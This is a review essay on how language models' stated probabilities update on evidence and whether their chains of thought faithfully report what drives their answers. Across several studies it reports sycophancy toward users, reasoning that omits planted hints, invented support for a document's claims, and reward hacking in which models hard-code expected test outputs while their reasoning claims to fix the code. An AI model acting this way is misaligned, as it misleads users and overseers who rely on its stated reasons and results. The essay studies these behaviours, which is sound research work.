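The probabilities a model states before and after seeing evidence aren't enough to show that it updated wrongly. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) therefore also ask the model for likelihoods. The model states how probable a claim X is before the evidence E (its prior), and how probable E would be if X were true and if X were false. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods gives the posterior odds, and so the probability these numbers imply for X after the evidence.

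The model also states its posterior directly, and the error is the difference between the stated and implied posteriors. If a model gave the mechanic's figures of 0.30, 0.80 and 0.20, the implied posterior would be 0.63, so a stated posterior of 0.75 would be 0.12 too high. The method doesn't require knowing whether the alternator has failed, so it can also be used for questions without an agreed answer, such as moral ones. It can't detect an absurd prior or a misjudgment of the evidence if the model's stated posterior is consistent with them.

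Atwell and colleagues asked six models how unfinished conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behavior was acceptable in a given country. The typical error (root mean square) was large, ranging from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also asked each model how many times out of ten it would call the claim true if they kept asking. With this question, the error rose from 0.20 to 0.42 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.27 to 0.50 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Predicting this count is different from stating a credence, since a model with a credence of 0.70 could reasonably call the claim true all ten times. The larger error therefore doesn't by itself show that models are bad at predicting their own answers.

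### When the user pushes a view

BASIL is designed mainly to measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An opinion can be evidence, so a model may move toward a user's opinion without being sycophantic. Atwell and colleagues therefore compared three versions of each question: one in which nobody gave an opinion, one in which a person with a common first name believed that X was true, and one in which the user believed it.

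The table shows the average effects as factors that multiply the odds, converted from the changes in log odds that Atwell and colleagues report. A factor of 1 means no change.

| Model | Effect of another person's opinion | Further effect if the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.96 | 3.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 1.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1.20 | 1.22 |
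| GPT-4o mini | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.09 | 1.07 |

The user's opinion had a statistically significant further effect in all six models. In the smallest Llama model, this effect would raise a credence from 0.50 to 0.76. In GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the same credence would rise only to about 0.52. GPT-4o mini responded far more to the fact that someone held the opinion than to who held it.

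Atwell and colleagues treat this further effect as sycophancy. That assumes the user's opinion is no better as evidence than a stranger's, which isn't always true. A mechanic asking about a car she has just examined probably knows more about it than a stranger does, and a model could reasonably give her view more weight.

The user's opinion took models further from Bayes' rule in some cases and closer to it in others. When a model moved toward the user, who always supported X, its error grew if its stated posterior was already above the implied one, and usually shrank if it was below. The error had to grow in the first case because a number that was already too high became higher still. Over all cases, the change in typical error was small, ranging from −0.03 for Mistral 7B to +0.06 for Llama 3.2 1B.

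Even these figures are hard to interpret, because Atwell and colleagues calculate the implied posterior from the original evidence alone and give the opinion no weight. If a model treated the opinion as modest evidence and updated by exactly the right amount, their method would count that as an error, even though the study's purpose was to separate such updates from flattery.

### When agreement with Bayes' rule is cheap

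A model's stated probabilities can also fit Bayes' rule closely without showing that the model can update. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a problem that earlier researchers had given to people. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model states the probability that the man is the doctor, then states it again after learning that one of them recently performed surgery. It also estimates the percentages of doctors and nurses who perform surgery.

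In 99 to 100 percent of trials, the models gave zero as the share of nurses who perform surgery. The likelihood ratio divides by that share, so it is infinite, and by the models' own answer whoever performed surgery must be the doctor. A second study described a pilot and a flight attendant and gave the clue that one of them had communicated with air traffic control. The likelihood ratio was infinite in 99.0 percent of GPT-4o's 840 responses and 95.6 percent of Claude's.

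Vitali and Banaji conclude that both models do the task accurately, though the stated posteriors still differed significantly from the implied ones. In the second study, 75.4 percent of GPT-4o's posteriors and 89.3 percent of Claude's were at least 0.95. But when the likelihood ratio is infinite, the right answer is certainty whatever the prior. A model can get close to that answer from the fact that flight attendants don't talk to air traffic control, without using its prior. A likelihood ratio of 4 would be a much better test, because the right posterior would then depend on the prior. People had usually allowed that some nurses perform surgery, so the same problem was a harder test for them.

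The order of the questions also affected the answers. When Claude estimated the percentages first, all 210 of its posteriors in the hospital study were exactly 1. When it gave the posterior first, the median was 0.95, which conflicts with the percentages it then stated. The model could see its earlier answers in each conversation, so some of the coherence may come from reusing those numbers.

The "hypocrisy" in the title refers to another part of the second study. The scenario described a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and a Person X who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. On scales from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, GPT-4o's median rating of Person X was 2 and Claude's was 1, while people's medians were 3 to 4. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocritical because the models had just used similar base rates. But if no nurses perform surgery,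 as these models nearly always answered in the first study, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors and Person X is mistaken. The models' own answers would therefore justify a low rating, at least for accuracy.

### Whether the stated number measures anything

Smolin and Wilder found that, for strong models, the stated probability recovers over 90 percent of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from many responses. This is evidence that these models' stated probabilities are more than plausible text, even though they depend heavily on the question and its position in the conversation.

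That percentage is the stated probability's improvement over guessing as a share of the inferred belief's improvement. Smolin and Wilder scored predictions by how often they put two cases in the right order, which guessing does half the time. If the inferred belief orders 90 percent of pairs correctly and the stated probability orders 86 percent, they improve on guessing by 40 and 36 percentage points, so the share is 36/40, or 90 percent. The share was smaller for weaker models, whose inferred beliefs also predicted their actions less accurately.

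Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the inferred belief predicts decisions in unfamiliar settings, by fitting their formula to two subject areas and two ways of presenting a decision, then applying it to a third area presented in a third way. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones. This is good evidence that a strong model's stated probability reflects something that also guides its decisions. It doesn't show that the probability changes correctly as evidence arrives, because each set of responses concerned a fixed body of information.

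Stated probabilities and decisions could also be correlated because something else, such as an obvious feature of the case, influences both. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) addresses this by changing a model's confidence directly. The researchers first measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, using token probabilities and by asking the models. They then repeated the questions and allowed the models to decline to answer.

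GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6 percent of the time. An increase of 0.10 in its token-based confidence from the first round lowered its probability of declining by about 12 percentage points, and this confidence was a far better predictor of declining than the question's difficulty or topic. Including stated confidence improved the prediction in all four models, even though stated confidence was worse than token-based confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

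The researchers took Gemma 3 27B's average activations on 25 questions where it was confident and subtracted its average activations on 25 where it wasn't. When they subtracted the resulting difference from the model's activations on new questions, it declined to answer 66.5 percent of the time at the strongest setting. When they added the difference instead, it declined 7.0 percent of the time.

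This experiment is less conclusive than the size of the effect suggests. The researchers defined confidence as the gap between the probability of the model's best answer and the probability of declining. The pattern therefore partly separates questions the model was inclined to decline from those it wasn't, and adding it could make the model decline less often even if the pattern contained no information about whether an answer was right. The analysis that attributes 67 percent of the effect to a change in confidence uses the same gap. The first-round measurements don't have this problem, because the model had no option to decline then, but they show only a correlation. The intervention also targeted confidence based on token probabilities, so it doesn't show that the number a model states when asked affects what it does.

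### How firmly a belief is held

Two agents can have the same credence and rightly respond differently to the same evidence. Suppose that, before any tosses, every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. Someone who has seen k heads in n tosses should then assign a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next toss. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 0.50. One more head raises the first credence to 0.60 but the second only to 0.51.

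Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief. Its weight is the number of new observations it is worth. They measured the weight in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, as follows:

1. They gave the model 64 tosses, either as a list of outcomes or as a summary of how many were heads and how many were tails. The proportion of heads varied from trial to trial.
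2. They added 16 new tosses, of which 25 or 75 percent were heads.
3. They estimated how strongly the model's final answer depended on the old proportion and on the new one. The weight is 16 times the first dependence divided by the second.

An ideal observer gives the 64 old tosses together four times the weight of the 16 new ones, so the weight is 64 in either form. The table shows the weights for the question of how likely the next toss was to land heads.

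| Model | 64 tosses as a list | 64 tosses as a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3 32B | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3 235B | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 27 | 25 |

Every model gave a list of old tosses too little weight compared with the new ones, which resembles the human error of base-rate neglect. Larger models were no closer to a weight of 64 than smaller ones. The weight also depended on how the question was worded. Qwen3.5 397B gave the summary the weight of 25 observations under this question, but only 9 when asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses. An ideal observer would answer both questions from the same belief.

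In a more direct test, Li and colleagues chose lists and summaries that had led a model to estimates within 0.02 of each other, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models tested this way, the estimate then moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a list. In Qwen3.8 27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a list as after a summary. Only Qwen3 32B responded similarly to both. Someone who knew only the current estimate could not have predicted these differences.

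Whether a model seems to have learned anything can depend on how one measures its belief. When Llama 3.1 8B saw a list of 64 coin tosses, the token probability it gave to heads as the next outcome rose with the proportion of heads in the list, with a slope of 0.74. The number of heads it said to expect in 100 tosses hardly changed, with a slope of 0.02. When a source instead told the model how likely heads was, the stated number responded but the token probability didn't.

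Li and colleagues suggest that the models work out each answer afresh from the text they can attend to, and keep no count of the evidence behind a belief. In one test, they planted a belief that no text supported by briefly altering a model's activations, so that it answered as if it had seen a different share of heads. In the two smallest models, the planted belief survived a neutral passage about a library, but 16 new tosses removed most of it. A belief based on a real list of tosses survived better. In Qwen3.8 27B, however, the planted belief lasted at least as well as one based on a real list, so the explanation may not fit every model design.

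Reasoning largely corrected the weight that models gave to the evidence. When three of the Qwen models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 observations, whether they were listed or summarized. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count, so the written numbers did affect the answer. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 weighted both forms at close to 64 observations, though Claude's reasoning can't be switched off. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a list.

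These results show much better reasoning than those from He and colleagues, but the tasks differ. A model can record everything that matters about a series of coin tosses in two numbers, but it can't do this for a contested opinion or the reviews of a paper. Li and colleagues leave open whether a model can predict the weight of its own beliefs. If it can't, it could report its credence accurately and still be unable to say how much the next piece of evidence should or will change that credence.

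### Training a model to update by Bayes' rule

Atwell and colleagues tried to make models' updates more coherent both by correcting the stated probabilities afterward and by training the models. Their correction adjusts a model's priors to match how often such claims turn out to be true. If this multiplies a prior's odds by some factor, the correction multiplies the odds of the corresponding stated posterior by the same factor. Adjusting priors and posteriors together lowered the average squared error between stated and implied posteriors, whereas adjusting the priors alone raised it.

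The improvement is smaller than it appears. The correction also multiplies the odds of the implied posterior by that factor, so the ratio between stated and implied odds stays the same and only the difference in probability changes. If the stated odds are twice the implied ones, the two probabilities might be 0.67 and 0.50, or 0.95 and 0.90. The difference is smaller in the second case, but in both cases the model has misjudged the strength of the evidence by a factor of 2.

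Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in their main comparison, using two methods that don't require anyone to know the right answer. In BayesSFT, they selected the 600 cases in which the model's stated posterior was closest to the one implied by its own prior and likelihoods, and trained it to repeat those posteriors whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. In BayesDPO, they showed the model pairs of possible posteriors and trained it to prefer the one closer to the implied posterior.

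Both methods significantly reduced the error. They also reduced the additional effect of an opinion being the user's rather than someone else's, which had multiplied the odds by 3.20. This factor fell to 1.13 after BayesSFT and 1.50 after BayesDPO. But BayesSFT made the model much more responsive to other people's opinions, which had hardly affected the original model and now multiplied the odds by 1.93. When Atwell and colleagues asked each question five times, the total effect of the user's opinion, compared with no opinion, rose from 1.66 to 2.17 after BayesSFT and fell to 1.41 after BayesDPO.

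Another approach is to train models on correct updates instead of their own most consistent ones. According to Atwell and colleagues, Qiu and co-authors trained models to imitate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian, and the benefits appeared to carry over to tasks outside the training. But researchers can construct an ideal Bayesian only for problems where they know how strong the evidence is.

Training for consistency avoids that requirement but doesn't correct the prior or the likelihoods. Atwell and colleagues reward a model when its stated posterior is consistent with its stated prior and likelihoods, even if those are poor. A model would get a perfect score if it rated every piece of evidence as equally likely whether or not the hypothesis was true, and never changed its stated probability.

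## Changing the evidence or the reasoning to see what drives the answer

Suppose a mechanic says a lit warning lamp convinced her that the alternator has failed, but an outsider suspects the owner talked her into it. The outsider could show her the same lamp again and have the owner say nothing. If her credence is lower this time but she gives the same explanation, the explanation left something out. This test applies Gibbs's view that what would make an agent revise a credence shows what the credence is based on.

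The mechanic would remember the first occasion, which spoils the test. Researchers can start a language model afresh each time and change only one part of its prompt, as Sarfati and colleagues did when they removed news articles from forecasting prompts. They can also rewrite the model's reasoning partway through and make it continue from there. In both cases, they check whether the answer and the explanation change together.

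### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define what such tests can look for. They treat a response as a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A. If the reasoning is faithful, whatever in the prompt affects the answer does so through the reasoning. Otherwise, some information takes a shortcut from the prompt to the answer. This gives them three conditions:

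- The reasoning is sufficient if it settles the answer. Formally, H(A | C) is low, where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain someone who has read the reasoning still is about the answer.
- It is complete if it captures everything in the prompt that affects the answer. Formally, I(P; A | C) is close to zero, which means that someone who has read the reasoning learns almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt.
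- It is necessary if the answer depends causally on it, so that changing the reasoning would change the answer.

The mechanic whom the owner swayed can give a sufficient explanation, since anyone who follows her odds calculation arrives at 0.63. But her explanation isn't necessary, because the calculation played no part in her belief. Reasoning can also be necessary but incomplete, for example if a model needs it to reach the answer but leaves out a hint that changed the answer.

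The first two conditions, sufficiency and completeness, aren't quite logically independent, although Jia and colleagues describe them that way. I(P; A | C) cannot exceed H(A | C), so reasoning that leaves no doubt about the answer is automatically complete. In practice, reasoning can still measure as sufficient but incomplete, because the researchers measure sufficiency with a second model that reads the reasoning, and completeness mainly with the model under test.

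To measure completeness and necessity, they mostly calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the model's representation of the prompt and of the reasoning. They checked their measures on questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four language model judges, Qwen3 8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B in 54.3 percent. The sensitivity and entropy measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful. Another measure of necessity, which blocks the answer's access to the reasoning, ranked DeepSeek as more faithful instead. With only two models, a measure that ranked them at random would get the order right half the time.

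### Planted hints

In the best-known test of completeness, from 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added biases to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted toward the bias, but their reasoning did not mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

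Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended this test to 12 reasoning models from nine developers, using 498 multiple-choice questions. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. If it switches to that option, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. For these cases only, a classifier reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

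The five kinds of hint that add text to the prompt produced 10,276 switches. Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge, found an acknowledgment in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size. Young also counted acknowledgments with a second method, which searched the reasoning for keywords and, when it found none, asked a panel of three other language models. The table compares the two methods.

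| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

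The professor's hint has the highest rate by keyword search and the second-lowest by the judge. The keyword search counts any mention of the hint, whereas Young told the judge to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. So models seem to have mentioned the professor nearly every time, but in almost half the cases the judge did not find that the stated argument relied on his opinion.

The wording of the hints probably matters too. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 percent of the hints in Young's test, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young gives three likely reasons: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. It is therefore hard to judge a model from a single percentage without knowing how the researchers obtained it.

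Some of the switches may have happened by chance. A sixth kind of hint only moved the target option to the top of the list, and 186 switches followed. If about as many happened by chance under every other hint, chance would account for more than a quarter of the 650 switches toward a supposed earlier answer. Leaving a hint out of the reasoning isn't a fault if the hint had no effect. Young's method also misses hints that change only a model's confidence. It would record no influence if a hint raised the model's confidence in the target from 0.10 to 0.40 but the model still preferred another option.

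Models mention hints much more often in their reasoning than in the final answers that users see. Judged by keywords alone, an average of about 87.5 percent of reasoning texts and 28.6 percent of final answers mentioned the hint. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but they may have given only the answer because the prompt told them to select exactly one.

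Nearly all of these hints were misleading, and models may treat useful ones differently. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. People mostly give a model information to help it, so acknowledgment rates for misleading hints may be higher than the rates in ordinary use.

### Opposite answers with similar reasoning

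*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) studies cases where a document contradicts what a model learned in training. The model must decide which to trust, so a faithful explanation would have to reflect how sure it was of what it had learned.

The study used 200 factual questions, half about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages and half about obscure ones. Each came with a document that gave a wrong answer. The eight "models" were really six, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each took part both with and without extended thinking. Every model received each question in three versions:

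- In the conflict version, the conversation contained the model's earlier answer. The user then said that a source gave a different one and asked the model to think step by step.
- In the document version, the model had to answer from the document alone.
- In the own-knowledge version, it had to rely on what it knew, and the prompt warned that the document might contain errors.

The model wrote its reasoning, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and then gave its answer. Jeripity Venkata compared the conflict and own-knowledge versions of obscure questions and found 71 pairs in which the same model accepted the document's claim in one version and rejected it in the other.

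To compare the reasoning in each pair, Jeripity Venkata deleted phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", then used a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average similarity was 0.784 when the answers were opposite, 0.817 when they were the same, and 0.140 for texts about different questions. Reaching the opposite answer therefore made little difference to what the models wrote.

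In one example, the document claimed that Tsutomu Seki was a politician. Claude went along with the document once and rejected it once, but both times it recalled that he was a Japanese astronomer who had discovered a comet and taught guitar. The similarity was 0.916. Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of a chain of thought states the model's knowledge of the subject, which stays the same whatever answer the model gives.

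But when Claude went along with the document, it also wrote that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician. That is a reason for its decision, but it barely affects the similarity score, which mostly reflects what a text is about. The deleted phrases were also among those most likely to show whether the model had trusted the document or itself. And because the instructions differed between the two versions, Claude could honestly report very similar reasoning and still reach opposite answers.

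The samples were also small, with between 3 and 13 pairs for each model. GPT-4o, with 12 pairs, was the only model whose reasoning was reliably less similar (by 0.132) when its answers differed. The comparison leaves out every response that matched neither the correct answer nor the document's, including hedged ones. These made up 22 to 51 percent of a model's responses to obscure questions in the conflict version, and they may include the cases where the model was most evenly split between the two answers. Jeripity Venkata had no access to the models' activations and claims only correlations, so the study can't show what caused the decisions.

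Self-rated confidence was slightly more informative. On obscure questions, models were more confident if they had known the answer before seeing the document, but the correlation was 0.134, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in confidence. Among these questions, confidence was unrelated to the number of views of the Wikipedia page. Less confident models were also more likely to accept the document's claim. Jeripity Venkata therefore advises people who monitor models to read the confidence rating instead of the argument.

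A correlation of 0.134 is weak support for that advice. A five-point scale may miss finer differences, since Gemini chose 5 in 91 percent of its responses. The models also gave their ratings after writing the reasoning, so a rating may only summarize that reasoning, as Jeripity Venkata acknowledges.

Some models invented support for what they had just read. Jeripity Venkata searched 2,763 responses that accepted the document's claim for signs that the model said it already knew the claim independently. The search flagged 15.2 percent of responses from Llama 4 Maverick and 3.6 to 6.2 percent from the other models, though about 40 percent of the flagged cases were false alarms. After reading that The Hague was in Douglas County, Llama wrote that it had found a village called The Hague in Nebraska, but no such village exists. People did something similar in the experiments on choice blindness.

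### Cutting the reasoning short

Also in 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning instead of the prompt. They cut it short, inserted mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with meaningless filler. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied widely from task to task.

In forced answering, the first of these methods, researchers stop the reasoning partway and make the model answer at once. If it gives the same answer as it does after reasoning in full, the rest of the text wasn't needed to reach that answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana and colleagues) as evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

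Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, used the most extreme version, which allows no reasoning, on 100 grade-school math problems. The answers with and without reasoning differed in 54 percent of cases for GPT-5.2, 44 percent for DeepSeek V3.2, 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Mehta counts the reasoning as faithful in these cases.

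That label is misleading, because a person who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can still explain honestly how to work it out, and a model whose reasoning changes its answer may have described that reasoning wrongly. The figures are also doubtful. Claude's rate rose from 27 to 89 percent when Mehta sampled five solutions per problem instead of one, but Mehta scored each solution separately, so the number of solutions should not affect the average.

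### Inserting errors into easy and hard problems

Written reasoning seems to matter more when a model finds the problem hard. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took a model's correct multi-step solutions, changed one step in each, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The change might be a wrong number in a calculation or a confident statement that a wrong option was correct.

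The model could ignore the error, notice and correct it, or give a wrong answer. The table shows how often the answer was wrong, with the model's usual accuracy on each kind of task in parentheses.

| Model | Grade-school math | Exam questions in many subjects | Hard reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
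| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama fit the pattern well. DeepSeek's model rarely followed the errors, even though it often got these tasks wrong. Jia and Mu attribute this partly to its training in reasoning, which seems to have taught it to check its steps.

The comparison between columns isn't entirely fair because the math problems had different kinds of errors from the rest, so Jia and Mu tested the same kind of error on easy and hard tasks. When they changed numbers in Gemma's reasoning, it gave wrong answers on 3.9 percent of the grade-school problems and 64.5 percent of harder arithmetic puzzles. On logic and counting puzzles, the rate was only 16 to 19 percent, perhaps because the numbers had less to do with the solution. Among the exam questions, which all had the same format, it ranged from 7.5 percent for high-school psychology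 to 53.7 percent for a subject called global facts.

Any disturbance might make a model fail on a hard problem, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that it followed the inserted step. But continuations that ended in a wrong answer repeated more of the inserted words than those in which the model ignored the error, which suggests that it followed the step in many cases. Automatic scoring exaggerated the effect. Two people checked a random sample and found a rate of 24 percent on the puzzles, compared with 44 percent by the study's own labels. The 24 percent was still higher than the rates of 15 percent for exam questions and zero for grade-school math.

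Jia and Mu point out that a model can ignore an inserted error and still have reported its reasoning faithfully. A mechanic who finds a wrong number in her notes and carries on with the right one may have described her thinking accurately. If a model follows the error, its answer depends on the text (necessity), but the text could still leave out other influences. The three models have fewer than 10 billion parameters each, so the pattern may not hold for much larger ones.

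### Picking out the steps that mattered

Even if a chain of thought affects the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which parts affected it. To measure a step's importance, Du and colleagues had the model finish its response 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, and compared how often it reached its original answer.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark made no difference, while the second raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to 94 percent, even though the two sound equally important.

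Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95 percent sure that it changes this probability by more than 10 percentage points. In most of their math problems, only 1.8 percent of the steps that Qwen3 1.7B wrote with its thinking mode off were consequential. Responses to harder problems more often contained at least one such step, which agrees with what Jia and Mu found by inserting errors.

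The researchers then asked four language models, including Qwen3 1.7B itself, to pick out the consequential steps from the text. The best one scored only about a ninth of the maximum possible given sampling noise. Training the models for the task helped, mainly on responses that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5 percent of steps that the trained models ranked highest, 55 to 60 percent were consequential when the final answer was wrong, but only 8 to 16 percent when it was right. Part of this difference may arise because, in wrong responses, the step that states the final answer is often consequential and is easy to spot.

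All of these readers were language models, so people might do better or worse. Du and colleagues acknowledge that if a model reliably solves a problem from any starting point, their measure counts none of its steps as consequential, even if it couldn't have solved the problem without writing some of them. This casts doubt on their inference that, with thinking mode on, the model had effectively solved more problems before it started. Turning on thinking mode raised from 24 to 61 percent the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onward. But each of the 50 continuations contained further reasoning, so the model may only have become more reliable at working out the answer as it wrote.

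### Whether silence about a hint matters

A model that doesn't mention a hint may still have told the truth about everything else. It might use the professor's opinion to decide which option to examine first, and then find real grounds for choosing it. No explanation lists every influence, and leaving one out is different from inventing a reason. Hint tests are also artificial. Young notes that Arcuschin and colleagues distinguish faithfulness in hint tests from the faithfulness of reasoning in general, though they too found frequent unfaithfulness in more natural settings.

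An omission can nevertheless make the rest of an explanation misleading. Suppose the lamp raises the mechanic's credence from 0.30 to 0.63, the owner's insistence raises it further to 0.80, and the mechanic mentions only the lamp. What she says about the lamp is true, but a listener who takes it to explain the whole change will infer a likelihood ratio of about 9.3 for the lamp instead of 4, and will trust lamps too much in future.

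The hint may also keep the remaining reasons from affecting the answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3 1.7B, this time with thinking mode on, 100 descriptions of people's behavior and asked whether the person was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58 percent of the responses contained at least one consequential step. With a hint that the person was not in the wrong, only 15 percent did, and the model agreed with the hint 95 percent of the time. In most cases, the hint had apparently determined the verdict before the reasoning began, so even sentences that mentioned the hint didn't change the verdict.

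This answers the objection well when a hint is strong enough to decide the answer by itself, but the evidence comes from one small model making moral judgments. When a hint only tips a close decision, the stated reasons may have influenced the answer more than the hint did. A test that records only whether the reasoning mentions the hint doesn't distinguish these cases.

### Training models to give faithful reasons

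Rewarding correct answers doesn't reliably make reasoning more faithful. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found modest improvements from such training, which soon leveled off. When models learned to exploit flaws in how they were rewarded, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

Jia and colleagues kept the rewards for correct results but tried four ways of changing how the model learns from them. The most consistent, CoT Gradient, lets only the reasoning text contribute directly to changes in the model's parameters. Two others block the direct route from prompt to answer during learning. The fourth disturbs the model's representation of the prompt to make it harder for the model to rely on the prompt directly.

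They first trained Gemma 3 1B on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75 percent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. All four methods made the model mention these hints much more often, and with CoT Gradient it also solved many more of the problems with wrong hints.

To test whether the mentions affected the answer, the researchers changed the hinted number either in the prompt or in the reasoning and measured which change affected the answer more. With ordinary training, the answer depended more and more on the number in the prompt. With CoT Gradient and the two blocking methods, it depended at least about as much on the number in the reasoning as on the one in the prompt.

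In a second task, larger Gemma models had to repair faulty programs, and the reward depended only on tests the models could see. Under every training method, the models learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. Their reasoning almost never revealed this after ordinary training but usually did after CoT Gradient, although the models still cheated.

The reasoning revealed more but was not necessarily more honest. In an example from Jia and colleagues, the models trained with three of the new methods describe faults in the program and introduce "a corrected version", but the code that follows, still inside the reasoning, is the table of expected outputs. A programmer who reads the code can see the trick, but the stated reason for writing it is false.

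The third experiment tested whether the benefit carries over to hints absent from training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on math problems without hints, then gave it problems with wrong hints. The model followed the wrong hints about as often after CoT Gradient as after ordinary training. But when it followed them after CoT Gradient, about 90 percent of its reasoning texts at least implicitly revealed the hint's influence, whereas ordinary training made such signs less frequent over time.

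Another approach is to reward the explanation itself. Jia and colleagues describe work by Hase and Potts, who reward reasoning that helps a second model predict what the first will do when the input changes. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly propose that trainers change the factor given as decisive in the reasoning, and reward the model if its new answer is what its explanation implies. For example, if the explanation for suspecting the alternator is that the lamp is lit, they would run the model again with the lamp off in the prompt.

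Pres and colleagues argue for this approach but do not test it. They warn that a model could become consistent in useless ways, such as by answering so cautiously that it never contradicts itself, so they want to combine the approach with ordinary training for helpfulness. If the model had a second sufficient reason, as in the cases that concerned Gibbs, its answer would stay the same with the lamp dark, and the trainers would penalize a true but incomplete explanation.

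## Comparing stated reasoning with internal activations

Researchers can change a prompt or a chain of thought to learn what a model's answer depends on. This doesn't show what the model had already computed when it wrote a particular sentence, so they also compare the text with the activations behind it. The comparison can be no more accurate than the method used to read the activations, and researchers can best check that method on a task where they can calculate the correct credence after every token.

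### Small networks with known posteriors

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) built such tasks from hidden Markov models, which are processes that move at random among a few states and emit a token with every move. An observer sees only the tokens and has to work out which state the process is probably in.

One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone who starts watching at a random point gives each position in the pattern a credence of 1/3. If she then sees 0 followed by 1, conditionalization makes her certain that R comes next. If she sees 1 followed by 0, her credence is 1/2 that the fixed 0 comes next and 1/2 that the fixed 1 does. Either way, her credence that the next token is a 0 is 1/2. But her credence that the token after that is a 0 is 1 in the first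 case and only 1/4 in the second. A network that kept only its prediction for the next token could not tell these cases apart and would predict the following token less accurately.

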